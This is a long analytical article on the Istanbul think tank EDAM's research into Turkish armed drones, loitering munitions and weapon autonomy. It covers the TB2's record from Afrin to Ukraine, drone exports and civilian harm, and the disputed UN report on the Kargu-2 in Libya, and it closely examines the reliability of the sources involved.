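# EDAM's defence research on Turkish drones, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

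## EDAM's defence programme and its definitions of autonomy

The Centre for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies, known by its Turkish initials, EDAM, is a think tank in Istanbul. According to its *About Us* page, it works mainly on foreign policy and security, relations with the European Union, energy, economics, arms control and cyber policy. From 2018 into the early 2020s, as Turkey became a maker and exporter of armed drones, EDAM also published research on these aircraft, on self-destroying weapons called loitering munitions, and on how artificial intelligence might change war. The analyst Can Kasapoğlu led this work. He and his co-authors wrote while events were still unfolding, relied mostly on public material, and openly wanted the Turkish programme to succeed, all of which affects how far readers can rely on their findings.

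### The organisation and its publications

Sinan Ülgen, a former diplomat who helped negotiate Turkey's customs union with the EU, founded EDAM in 2005, according to the On Think Tanks directory entry *Ekonomi ve Dis Politika Arastirmalar Merkezi*. He still directs it. He also founded and manages Istanbul Economics, a consultancy that advises companies on entering markets and on political risk in Turkey, according to EDAM's *Executive and Supervisory Board* page. The chairman is Tacan İldem, a retired ambassador who was a NATO assistant secretary general from 2016 to 2020.

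According to EDAM's *Institutional and Legal Structure* page, the centre accepts funding for particular projects, matching grants and institutional donations, and splits the cost of joint projects with its partners. The page lists no donors, so readers can't tell from it who paid for a given study of Turkish weapons. That would be useful to know when the study recommends that Turkey invest more in them.

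EDAM published its defence research mainly as long studies and short notes. The long studies appeared in a numbered series, Foreign Policy & Security. The most important for drones is Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir's *The Rising Drone Power* (2018), the fourth number of that year, which covers topics from the theory of robot swarms to Turkish export deals in thirty pages. The short notes, on breaking events, went into a second series. EDAM's *Defense Intelligence Sentinel* page lists eleven of them, from February 2021 to November 2023. Kasapoğlu wrote eight. In one, from October 2021, he considered whether a Ukrainian drone strike in the Donbas could set Turkey and Russia against each other. His last is dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The three later notes are two by Elif Karaalioğlu on nuclear dangers in Ukraine and one, under EDAM's own name,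 on lessons from the war about new military technology.

### Kasapoğlu, his colleagues and his successors

Kasapoğlu has a master's degree from the Turkish Military Academy and a doctorate from the Turkish War College. He later held fellowships at the NATO Defense College in Italy and at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. These details come from *Can Kasapoğlu*, his biography at the Hudson Institute, the American think tank where he is now a nonresident senior fellow. The biography does not mention EDAM.

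Can Kasapoğlu signed the drone study as "Defense Analyst" in June 2018. By October 2021 he was signing as director of EDAM's Security and Defense Program. He still had that title when he began to write for the Hudson Institute, whose undated page *Dr. Can Kasapoğlu* lists him as a guest contributor and as director of the EDAM program.

It is uncertain when Kasapoğlu stopped directing EDAM's defence programme. His latest piece in EDAM's list of its selected works on NATO, compiled in July 2026, is on Iran's missiles and drones and dates from 31 July 2023. A speaker's biography, *Dr. Can Kasapoğlu*, apparently written for a Turkish AI event in 2024, describes him as both a Hudson senior fellow and EDAM's programme director, but this is weak evidence because organisers often reuse old biographies. By June 2026 EDAM's *Research Team* page listed neither Kasapoğlu nor any director for defence.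 He most likely left between 2024 and mid-2026, but he could have gone earlier if the biography was already out of date.

He kept writing about Turkish military technology for other institutions. The Atlantic Council brief *Turkey's Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Capacity and NATO*, for example, covers artificial intelligence, robotics and directed-energy weapons. It continues themes from his EDAM years, but its findings are not EDAM's.

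Barış Kırdemir, then at the University of Warsaw, co-wrote the 2018 study. Sine Özkarasahin worked with Kasapoğlu on defence at EDAM but is not listed as an author of the Sentinel notes.

EDAM's defence writing now comes largely from board members and retired officials. *2026'ya Bakış* (2026), the centre's outlook for the year by İldem, Ülgen and colleagues, has chapters by Yavuz Türkgenci on trends in the defence industry, by Nihat Kökmen, a retired air force lieutenant general, on defence-industrial ties with the United States, and by Ülgen on artificial intelligence and international relations. Türkgenci and Kökmen both sit on the board. Kökmen's tone is cooler than that of the 2018 study. He accepts the official figure of about 80 percent domestic content for Turkish drones, but warns that the critical parts Turkey still buys abroad put the upkeep of these aircraft at risk. Retired diplomats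 had always done some of this work. Fatih Ceylan, for instance, wrote EDAM's December 2020 paper on defences against drones. But EDAM no longer has a full-time weapons analyst supported by a programme. None of the newest items it listed for April to June 2026 is by Kasapoğlu, and most are İldem's.

### Working from open sources

Kasapoğlu specialises in open-source defence intelligence, which means drawing military conclusions from material that anyone can obtain. The 2018 study made little use of fieldwork. Its footnotes show that Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir relied on American and European research institutes and the trade publisher Jane's for theory and foreign programmes. For Turkish events they relied heavily on Anadolu Agency, the state news agency, on Turkish newspapers, and on the Twitter accounts of the defence ministry, the state procurement body and Baykar, which makes the Bayraktar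 TB2 armed drone.

An official delivery notice is a reasonable guide to how many aircraft a force has received. A manufacturer is unlikely to invent the buyer in a press release about an export contract. Footage can show that a type of weapon was used in a particular campaign, and sometimes which munition it carried.

Video released by an army is poor evidence of how well its weapons worked. In 2018 Turkey launched Operation Olive Branch against the Kurdish YPG militia around Afrin in northern Syria. On 22 February its artillery hit a convoy outside the town. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir took the armed forces' video of the strike to show that the gunners had successfully told military targets from nearby civilian vehicles. They added that drones had "apparently" played a major role by finding the target. But the video came from the side that fired and can't show who was in the vehicles, and the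 drones' role is Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir's inference. Armies also don't usually publish their misses, so a collection of released clips will make any weapon look more accurate than it is.

The paper describes how Turkey also circulated drone video on social media during the offensive, and it counts this among the drones' achievements, as a way to counter what the paper calls YPG disinformation. It does not acknowledge that its own method therefore requires corroborating video released to win an argument before relying on it.

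The study's count of militants killed with the TB2's help has a similar problem. It comes from a commentary that Necdet Özçelik wrote for Anadolu, and although it may be accurate, readers can't check how anyone counted the dead or decided who was a militant. Some of the study's conclusions also go beyond what open sources could settle. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir state that Turkish casualties would have been much higher without drones, which is plausible, but they don't compare the operation with a similar one fought without drones.

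Open sources are also of limited use for studying autonomy. Video of a strike looks much the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. Company brochures and trade articles describe what a weapon can do, or what its maker claims it can do, but not which mode a soldier used in a given strike. An investigator would need something like the weapon's stored data or its operators' testimony to learn that, and open sources rarely include either.

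### Armed drones and loitering munitions

Journalists use "drone" for two different kinds of weapon. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that releases weapons and returns to base. Turkish sources call it a SİHA, and English-language sources often call it a UCAV (uncrewed combat aerial vehicle). The TB2, the standard Turkish example, carried up to four small guided munitions made by the Turkish company Roketsan during the Afrin operation. Because the aircraft survives its attack, it can also spend hours watching an area, mark targets for jets, helicopters or artillery, and land with its weapons unused.

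A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes, hence the nickname "kamikaze drone". Size and endurance vary widely. The Israeli Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, can fly for six hours. The first version of the Turkish Alpagu, which soldiers launch from a tube, had a range of five kilometres and could fly for ten minutes. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir saw speed as the main attraction. The same munition searches and strikes, so less time passes between spotting a target and hitting it, which matters most against moving targets.

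Loitering munitions and armed drones differ in what happens to the aircraft, not in who or what selects the target. A soldier can steer a loitering munition all the way to impact, and an engineer could in principle build an armed drone that releases its missiles without human approval. People often confuse the type of weapon with how its target is selected, partly because the best-known weapon that attacks without human approval is a loitering munition.

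### In, on and out of the loop

The 2018 study uses a scale already common in the American literature to describe who selects the target. The study cites a 2015 introduction to the subject by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In this scale, the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

Remotely operated machines are at one end of the scale. They consist of an operator's station, a communications link and the robot, and they include planetary rovers, surgical robots and most military drones. The scale then sorts weapons by the role a person plays in using them.

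With a human *in the loop*, an operator must control the system constantly or frequently, especially when it selects and engages targets. The paper's example is guided munitions. A guided missile may steer itself for its whole flight, but it still belongs in this category because a person chose its target.

With a human *on the loop*, the machine detects and engages by itself whatever fits a description set in advance, while a person supervises. Examples are air and missile defence and the active protection systems fitted to tanks, which detect an incoming rocket and destroy it just before it arrives. The machine acts by itself because a crew could not react in time. In 2018, Turkish industry had just announced one active protection system, Pulat, developed with Ukrainian firms, and the electronics company Aselsan was working on another, Akkor, to stop projectiles within about 100 metres.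 Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir thought that bringing such systems into use would be a milestone for Turkey in on-the-loop autonomy.

With a human *out of the loop*, the system can decide to engage with minimal human intervention. The paper puts loitering munitions "that are able to detect and engage their targets" in this category, and names Israel's Harpy as one of the few in operational use. Harpy is an anti-radar weapon. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it detects a radar's emissions and dives on the source without anyone approving that particular target. The paper also mentions encapsulated torpedo mines, which stay under water and release a torpedo when a suitable vessel passes.

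That definition counts loitering munitions as out of the loop only if they find and attack targets by themselves. The same study describes Turkey's own small models, Alpagu and Kargu, as remotely controlled, though with "significant autonomy", so they are not out of the loop under that definition.

A weapon can be further along the scale without being more intelligent. Harpy responds to a radar signal, which is much simpler than recognising a truck in a video image, and sea mines have attacked ships without human approval since long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. The scale also doesn't measure how good the human control is. An operator counts as in the loop whether they have two seconds to approve a target or twenty minutes to study it.

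Armies have practical reasons to give their machines more autonomy. Remote control takes bandwidth and a lot of people. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir cite figures of 180 personnel to operate the American Reaper drone and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. A machine that handles more of its own flying and searching needs fewer operators and can carry on when an enemy jams the link.

The paper also cautions that there is "no black and white use of autonomy in modern warfare". Systems are autonomous to different degrees, depending on their tasks, their design philosophy and the technical capabilities of the country that makes them. A single machine can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. The Anka-S, a Turkish drone that its crew controls by satellite, can land by itself at a preset airfield if it loses contact, which makes it autonomous in landing but not necessarily in attacking.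 Calling a weapon "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without specifying the task and, if the weapon has more than one mode, which of them its operators had switched on.

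## The Bayraktar TB2, from Afrin to Ukraine

The Bayraktar TB2 is a small propeller-driven drone that Baykar first flew in 2014. *TB2 Bayraktar*, a briefing from the French institute IFRI (Péria-Peigné, 2023), gives its empty weight as 450 kilograms, its cruising speed as about 130 kilometres an hour and its theoretical endurance as 27 hours. Despite this modest performance, EDAM's 2018 study used the TB2 as its main example in arguing that drones could lift Turkey into a higher rank of military power. Over the next five years, several armies flew the TB2 in wars that tested this claim.

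### Skipping the industrial age

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir wrote that Turkey had come late to the weapons of the industrial age. It was not a leading maker of fighters or bombers, and it had no viable tank of its own until the Altay in the 2010s. They expected robotics and autonomy to change what makes a country strong in war, as gunpowder once had, and thought such changes could let "runner-ups" rise to the top. In their view, Turkey would start the new period ahead of most countries because it already made good small armed drones and guided munitions for them.

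The argument works only if the leading powers are slow to adopt the new weapons, but by the study's own figures the Pentagon went from about 170 drones in 2001 to more than 11,000 in 2014. Drones could hardly move Turkey ahead of the United States. The argument is more plausible if "rank" means standing among neighbours and middle powers.

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir gave three motives for the Turkish programme. The first was to reduce casualties. In February 2018 a guided missile killed five Turkish soldiers inside their armoured vehicle in northern Syria, and President Erdoğan cited the incident when he called for unmanned tanks. The second was to earn money from exports, because buyers pay for weapons that have already worked in combat. The third was to end Turkey's dependence on reluctant allies. The United States had imposed a three-year arms embargo after Turkey's 1974 intervention in Cyprus,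 and in later decades Congress blocked the sale of Predator and Reaper drones, as Kasapoğlu (2020) recalled in *Turkey's Drone Blitz Over Idlib*.

Péria-Peigné adds another reason. After the failed coup of 2016, the government purged almost half of the air force's 600 operational pilots, and drones helped to fill the gap.

### Finding and firing at Afrin

For evidence that the drones worked, Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir turned to Operation Olive Branch, the Afrin offensive of early 2018. By that spring Turkish forces had 46 TB2s, at least 23 of them armed, and the aircraft flew more than 4,000 hours during the campaign. The study repeats a count of enemy dead, from which one can work out the TB2's share:

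| The TB2's part | Reported dead | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fired the weapon | 449 | 13% |
| Found the target for another weapon | 680 | 20% |
| No reported part | 2,262 | 67% |
| Total | 3,391 | 100% |

The TB2 had a part in a third of the reported deaths, but another weapon caused three out of five of those deaths.

On these figures, TB2s spent about nine hours in the air for each person they killed directly. The aircraft's design explains why finding targets mattered more than firing at them. A TB2 with four light munitions can make at most four attacks, but its camera keeps working for the rest of the flight. Artillery has plenty of shells, but its crews often can't see what lies behind the next hill. A drone overhead can give them the target's position, and its operators can watch where the first rounds land and help the gunners correct their aim.

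All of these numbers come from Turkey, one of the belligerents, through its state news agency. The number of targets credited to drones for finding them is especially easy to inflate, since a drone might have had a target in view when the gunners already knew where to shoot. The split between targets the drones struck themselves and targets they found for the artillery is probably more reliable than the totals, because Turkey was eager to promote its armed drone and had little to gain from crediting the artillery.

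Reports of failures may also have been suppressed. Péria-Peigné writes that during the post-coup purges the government removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the TB2's command link. His source is Nordic Monitor, a website run by Turkish exiles hostile to Erdoğan, so his claim warrants some caution.

Afrin was also an easy test for the TB2. The YPG had shoulder-launched missiles, which threaten helicopters and low-flying aircraft, but no air force and no network of radar-guided missiles. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir could show that the drone was useful against a militia, but they had no evidence yet on how it would perform against a state.

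### Idlib and Libya

That evidence came two years later in Idlib, in north-western Syria, where an airstrike killed at least 33 Turkish soldiers in late February 2020. Brownsword reports in *Turkey's unprecedented ascent to drone superpower status* that Ankara blamed the Syrian government, although many suspected Russian aircraft. Turkey responded with Operation Spring Shield, a week of attacks on Syrian government forces in which drones did most of the flying. Sitki Egeli, a former Turkish procurement official, told Syria Direct in *Why were Turkey's drones so effective in Idlib?* (2020) that no regular army had used armed drones on this scale against another state before.

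Kasapoğlu analysed the operation that April for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Citing the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, he reported that drones had destroyed eight Pantsir and Buk air defence systems within a week. This was surprising because the defenders had the longer range. The TB2's main munition, the MAM-L, reached about 8 kilometres, or 14 with extra guidance, while a standard Pantsir could hit aircraft 20 kilometres away. A drone therefore had to fly at least six kilometres, and usually twelve, within the Pantsir's range before it could fire.

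Kasapoğlu's explanation was that other systems protected the TB2. KORAL, a jamming system with a range of about 200 kilometres, blinded the Syrian radars from Turkish soil. Turkish F-16s, guided by a radar aircraft, stayed in Turkish airspace and shot down the Syrian jets that came up to intercept the drones. He noted that drones had no real defence against even an old fighter. In 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25, a 1960s design, had shot down an American Predator.

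He also called payload the fleet's main weakness and put the TB2's at 55 kilograms. That figure must be too low for the later aircraft, because his own 2018 study described the TB2 carrying four MAM-Ls over Afrin, and four weigh 88 kilograms. Péria-Peigné's figure of "under 100 kg" is consistent with that load. In October 2020 Kasapoğlu wrote about the Aksungur, a submarine-hunting Turkish drone, in an issue of Jamestown's *Terrorism Monitor* that he shared with Horton, Foulkes and colleagues (2020).

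How much damage the drones did in Idlib is less certain. The Middle East Institute, in Washington, said Syria's losses "as a result of the drone campaign" included 3,000 soldiers and 151 tanks. Turkey's state news agency gave the same number of tanks for the whole operation, including those destroyed by artillery and jets, so it looks as if a Turkish total for all weapons was repeated as a total for drones. Plakoudas and Sofitis, writing in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, say that Turkey "grossly exaggerated" Syrian losses, though they don't doubt that the campaign was deadly. Small Wars Journal's *Turkey's Drone War in Syria* also raised doubts about the drones' range, their destructive power and how well they would survive elsewhere.

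Libya is closer to a controlled comparison, because the same side flew Turkish drones first with little support and later with much more. Tuna describes both phases in *Increasing Drones' Combat Effectiveness*, a 2024 article from the Turkish Police Academy. The UN-recognised government in Tripoli lost almost all of its 24 drones in the early fighting, mostly to Pantsirs that the United Arab Emirates had given Khalifa Haftar, the government's opponent. Turkey then sent jammers, air defence missiles and experienced officers. The government resumed its drone campaign and gained ground, and in 2020 Haftar's attack on Tripoli failed.

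Tuna concludes that drones alone cannot change the balance on a battlefield. The Libyan case supports this well, although Turkey sent the jammers and officers at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each mattered. The drones' advantage also shrank as opponents adapted. Haftar's crews switched off their radars and aimed with optical sensors, which let them hit some drones. In Idlib, Syrian soldiers stopped using the mobile phones that had given away their positions.

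### Karabakh and the "Turkish way of drone warfare"

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for Nagorno-Karabakh and won. It had about twenty TB2s, which it had bought so recently that Péria-Peigné thinks Turkish crews may have helped to fly them. Azerbaijan used them alongside Israeli loitering munitions and old propeller planes, which it flew by remote control over the Armenian lines as decoys. When air defence crews engaged the planes and gave away their positions, a TB2 or a loitering munition attacked them.

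Kasapoğlu analysed these campaigns together in *Techno-Geopolitics and the Turkish Way of Drone Warfare*, a brief the Atlantic Council published in 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its main idea is the "battle network", a set of sensors, command posts, weapons and data links through which one unit can fire at what another unit sees. In his account, Turkey succeeded because it treated drones as parts of such a network. The drones find targets for artillery, hunt air defences after jammers or decoys have been used against them, and strike vehicles directly.

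The brief's evidence is better for Karabakh than for Idlib. For Armenian losses, Kasapoğlu used Oryx, a website that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and video. It listed at least 152 tanks, 169 artillery pieces and 75 rocket launchers destroyed or damaged. But his figure of sixty air defence systems in two weeks comes from Azerbaijan's defence ministry. You also can't always tell from a photograph of a burnt-out tank what hit it. In an interview for the Turkish think tank SETA, Azerbaijani expert Agil Rustamzade estimated that drones destroyed 63 percent of the Armenian equipment lost.

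Critics argued that drones had not transformed anything, because artillery and rockets had done most of the killing in both wars. Kasapoğlu replied that artillery with drones overhead is "a different beast" from artillery without them. He pointed out that Russia, after its own experience in Syria, had paired its heavy guns with Orlan-10 drones.

This reply is persuasive about drones in general, and it fits the Afrin count, where finding targets mattered more than firing at them. It is a weaker case for the TB2 in particular, because the Orlan-10's job is to watch and report for the artillery, which an unarmed aircraft cheaper than the TB2 can also do. If the network won these wars, Turkey's advantage came as much from its jammers, data links and trained staff as from the drone, and buyers don't get all of that with the aircraft.

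Kasapoğlu also wrote that this way of fighting works best against enemies who can't combine information from many sensors into one picture, an important condition that the 2018 thesis did not include. Syrian and Armenian forces lacked this ability, but when he wrote, it was still unclear whether Russian forces would lack it too.

### Donbas and the invasion

Kasapoğlu (2021) had considered the Russian response a few months earlier in *Ukraine's Drone Strike in Donbass Can Spark a Turkish – Russian Escalation*, an EDAM note of 27 October 2021 on Ukraine's first known TB2 strike. Ukraine had bought the aircraft in 2019 and until then had used it mainly for reconnaissance. Kasapoğlu took the target to be a D-30 howitzer belonging to Russian-backed separatists in the east.

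He compared the size of the blast in the video with that in footage of a MAM-L strike in Karabakh, and judged that Ukraine had probably used the lighter MAM-C. The MAM-C is for soft targets, so Ukraine might not yet have had a munition that could threaten the separatists' armour.

The method is reasonable but coarse. A MAM-L weighs 22 kilograms, about 3.4 times as much as a 6.5-kilogram MAM-C. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so if explosive makes up a similar share of both weapons, the larger blast would be only about one and a half times as wide. Kasapoğlu was right to hedge with "suggests" and "probably", because that difference is hard to judge from two drone videos shot from different heights over different ground.

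The note warned that the Kremlin could retaliate against Turkey, as the drone's supplier, if Ukraine turned the single strike into a campaign. It also warned that Russia would bring more jamming equipment to the front, where observers had already spotted some.

Russia largely did not retaliate. President Putin complained to Erdoğan, and Turkey answered that it was not responsible for how Ukraine used the drones. The dispute went no further even as deliveries grew, according to *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports*, published in December 2023 by Crisis Group, an organisation that studies how to prevent wars.

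The jamming came later than expected. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, TB2s destroyed Russian air defence vehicles, howitzers and supply trucks. Düz, in *Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones*, the SETA report with the Rustamzade interview, took this as an answer to the sceptics. SETA is close to the Turkish government and the report defends the drones, but its explanation of their success is modest. Russian columns had driven beyond the cover of their own missiles, and Russian forces coordinated badly and held back on jamming for fear of disrupting their own radios. Düz also concedes that drones are vulnerable without electronic support. Feridun Tasdan, one of the experts interviewed, says the same of Idlib.

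Once Russia had organised its defences, the TB2 became much less useful. Plakoudas and Sofitis cite a RUSI study that found up to ten Russian jamming complexes for every 20 kilometres of front. According to Péria-Peigné, Ukraine probably never had more than twenty TB2s ready at once, and sightings became rarer after summer 2022. Ukraine publishes no figures for its TB2 losses and he calls the Russian ones "fantastical", so nobody outside the Ukrainian forces knows how many were lost. TB2s reportedly carried out strikes again in September 2023.

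Péria-Peigné calls the TB2 "a capable but limited system". He puts the life of a tactical drone in Ukraine at about ten sorties, while the RUSI study's figure for fixed-wing drones is about six flights. Both are averages for a class of aircraft, not measurements of the TB2, but they show why he emphasises price. If a TB2 costs about $5 million and lasts ten sorties, each sortie costs about $500,000 before munitions. At the same loss rate, an American Reaper, priced at about $20 million, would cost about $2 million per sortie.

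He credits the TB2 with helping to check the first Russian advance and acting as a decoy in the sinking of the cruiser Moskva. But he thinks its fame came partly from observers who assumed that every Ukrainian drone was a TB2, and partly from the Ukrainian government's skilful use of the footage. On this record, the TB2 gave states that couldn't afford much of an air force a usable one, but only while the enemy's air defences were absent, jammed or badly run, so it did not change war by itself.

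### Exports, civilian deaths and controls

The TB2 did less in Ukraine in 2022 than people had expected, but sales did not suffer and Baykar had its best year. Plakoudas and Sofitis call this a paradox. Most buyers, however, don't expect to fight Russia. Many African governments want to watch remote areas and attack insurgents who have few air defences, which is much closer to how the drone was used in Afrin than in Ukraine.

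The 2018 forecast about exports was right. According to Crisis Group, at least 26 states had Turkish drones by December 2023 and seven more were waiting for delivery. Baykar said it had 33 customer countries for its armed drones and had built more than 500 TB2s. These counts are now three years old, so they are not a reliable guide to the TB2's place in the market in 2026.

Turkey also gained politically from the sales. Kasapoğlu writes in an Atlantic Council brief that when Tunisia ran out of money for the Anka, another Turkish drone, Turkey's export bank lent it the funds, because a foothold in the North African market was worth more to Turkey than the payment. After a sale, the customer depends on Turkey for munitions, spare parts and software, much as Turkey once depended on its own suppliers.

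Turkey's own independence is less complete. In 2020 Canada stopped exporting the TB2's camera and targeting unit because Azerbaijan had used the drone in Karabakh. The Turkish company Aselsan had a replacement in service by the end of 2021, but Péria-Peigné reports that it performs less well and that foreign customers prefer to buy a different camera separately.

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir raised a concern about the casualty motive in 2018, asking whether leaders would become more willing to go to war if no soldiers' families had to grieve. In the 2022 brief, Kasapoğlu wrote that drones let Turkey "act more boldly beyond borders", which he counted as a gain. Crisis Group describes the same effect as a danger, because wars that are cheaper and safer for the attacker may become more frequent, while civilians remain at risk. Kasapoğlu and Crisis Group largely agree that drones make governments freer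 to use force, but disagree about whether that freedom is desirable.

Civilians have died in strikes by countries that buy Turkish drones, although it is not always clear which aircraft was responsible. In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopia had used Turkish drones against civilians in its war with Tigrayan rebels. Both governments denied it, but a Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey had briefly suspended exports after American criticism. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering, which the military had mistaken for a meeting of militants. Nobody has verified reports that the drone was Turkish. Kasapoğlu's brief lists Ethiopia among the TB2's customers but does not discuss civilian deaths.

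Some Western experts told Crisis Group that Turkey sells drones with "no questions asked". Turkish officials replied that the defence ministry reviews each sale with other agencies, and that contracts forbid attacks on civilians. Düz likewise writes that Turkey respects humanitarian law and weighs the risk of misuse before it sells, but outsiders have little means of checking these claims.

International rules put little pressure on Turkey. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among exporters, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the TB2 carries less than a fifth of that weight. The Arms Trade Treaty is binding and requires exporters to assess the risks of a sale, but as of December 2023 Turkey had signed but not ratified it. Crisis Group urged Turkey to ratify the treaty and to work out common safeguards with its NATO allies.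 Crisis Group also accepted that an exporter has little control over a weapon after selling it, and that commercial and political interests often keep governments from cancelling later sales.

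## The Kargu-2 and the disputed attack in Libya

In 2018 Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir wrote mainly about aircraft such as the TB2, but one of the three goals they set for Turkish industry was to build better loitering munitions. They thought Turkey had made a promising start with two small models, the Alpagu and the Kargu. Three years later the Kargu-2 became notorious when UN investigators linked it to what many journalists took to be the first attack by a "killer robot".

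### The Harop lesson and the swarming forecast

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir concluded from Azerbaijan's use of Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 that loitering munitions suited fights with moving targets or with civilians close by. The Harop cruises at 185 kilometres an hour and can dive on a target from any direction and at any angle. They warned Turkish planners against treating loitering munitions as only a special forces weapon, and thought advanced models could be crucial in conflicts that might grow into a war between states.

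The evidence for this was thin in 2018. They cited a Washington Post report that Azerbaijan had used Harops in the 2016 clashes, but gave no count of hits or misses. The 2020 war, in which Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions alongside its TB2s, supports the advice better.

The Turkish weapons were also much smaller than the Harop. Turkey's special forces received the first Alpagus and Kargus in late 2017, and Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir admitted that the industry had a long way to go on endurance and payload. The Kargu still has only about a twelfth of the Harop's six-hour endurance. Its state-owned manufacturer, STM, now lists a flight time of a little over 30 minutes and a range of 10 kilometres.

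They described both Turkish models as "remotely controlled with a fire-and-forget function" and as having "significant autonomy". These descriptions are compatible, because the operator of a fire-and-forget weapon picks the target and the weapon then follows it without further help. The autonomy lay in software that classified and tracked targets using the camera image and could guide the attack without GPS.

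Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir also wrote that the two weapons "might be expected to acquire initial swarming capabilities by 2019", a date they took from the Turkish news outlet Habertürk. In a swarm, many machines coordinate by following simple rules, without a central controller. By June 2021 STM was advertising that up to 20 Kargu-2s could work together, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). In July 2025 STM (2025) released a video of six Kargus attacking a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel. In January 2026, 20 Kargus took part in what STM (2026) called Turkey's first swarm test with live warheads, at a range near Ankara. The forecast is hard to judge because Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir didn't say what would count as "initial". It may have been right if a few drones flying together in trials are enough, but it was about seven years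 too early if swarming means an attack with real explosives.

### The UN Panel's wording

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya investigates breaches of the Libya sanctions for the Security Council. In March 2021 the United Nations (2021) published the Panel's 548-page report, S/2021/229. The report mentions the Kargu-2 in a passage on how Turkish equipment had turned the war in favour of the Tripoli government. Paragraph 63 starts with the government's offensive, Operation Peace Storm, which the prime minister announced on 27 March 2020. It then lists the frigates, air defence guns, howitzers, rocket launchers and TB2s that supported the offensive. The two sentences that caused the dispute follow this list.

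In the first, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. Because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if TB2s had carried out all of these attacks. Readers can't tell from "remotely" who chose the targets, since the Panel goes on to use "remote" for air attacks in general. The wording also groups "other loitering munitions" with autonomous weapons, although many loitering munitions have a human in the loop.

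In the second sentence, the Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators. This could refer to software on every Kargu-2 or to settings chosen for these missions. The weapons may also have had a data link even if they didn't require one.

The Panel summed this up as "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", which describes what the weapon can do, not what it did in a particular attack. The word "find" adds significantly to what Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir had described. A fire-and-forget weapon pursues a target that a person has already picked, while one that also finds its target selects it after launch.

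The Panel made a stronger claim in paragraph 64, where it wrote that the retreating troops suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". It used "and" instead of "or", so it evidently believed that both kinds of weapon had attacked. It still didn't specify which mode the Kargu-2s were in, and it didn't write anywhere in the passage that one had killed anybody.

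The "significant casualties" in the paragraph are losses of Pantsir air defence systems, which the Panel had named in the previous sentence. Some readers missed this, including the journalist James Vincent, who took the casualties to be Haftar's troops in an article for The Verge. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook.

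The sourcing is weak for such an important claim. One footnote covers the whole passage on how the war changed. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but doesn't show which of these supports the sentences on the Kargu-2. Aviation Week's *UN*, a news story on the report, attributes the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source belongs to the next sentence, about Turkish jamming.

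The Panel refers readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for information on the Kargu-2. The Panel used such infographics to document breaches of the arms embargo, so the annex is relevant to whether Turkey delivered the weapon, but much less to how anyone used it.

The date is also uncertain. Press reports placed the attack in March 2020, when the prime minister announced the offensive, but the Panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 strike. It listed the delivery as "identified" on 27 May 2020, the date the Panel learned of it, though the weapons may have arrived earlier. According to the Panel's summary, Haftar lost the western coast in April and the outskirts of Tripoli by early June, so an attack on his retreating troops more likely happened between April and early June than in the last five days of March.

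Much of this uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating that a drone able to select its own targets "attacked soldiers", and only then adds "if confirmed". *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quotes the Panel's first sentence but replaces the armed drones and the "or" with an ellipsis, which made the sentence look like a plain finding that autonomous weapons had hunted people down.

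### Was the Kargu-2 there, and could it attack alone?

The Kargu-2 was almost certainly in Libya. The Panel held Turkey responsible for sending it, and anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that forces there had used it multiple times. The sources had no obvious reason to make that up, because it amounted to admitting a breach of the embargo. Turkey did not give the Panel detailed answers about its arms shipments.

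It is harder to say whether the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link, because two functions fit that description. In one, the operator marks a target and the drone's software keeps following it even if the link fails. In the other, the drone searches an area for anything that matches a category, such as "vehicle" or "person", and attacks what it finds. Both work "without data connectivity", but a person chooses the target only in the first.

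STM advertised an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2 and wrote that its onboard learning algorithms let it respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) quotes Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists helped to start the debate. He said nobody knew whether an operator had used the Kargu-2 autonomously against people, "but we know the weapon can".

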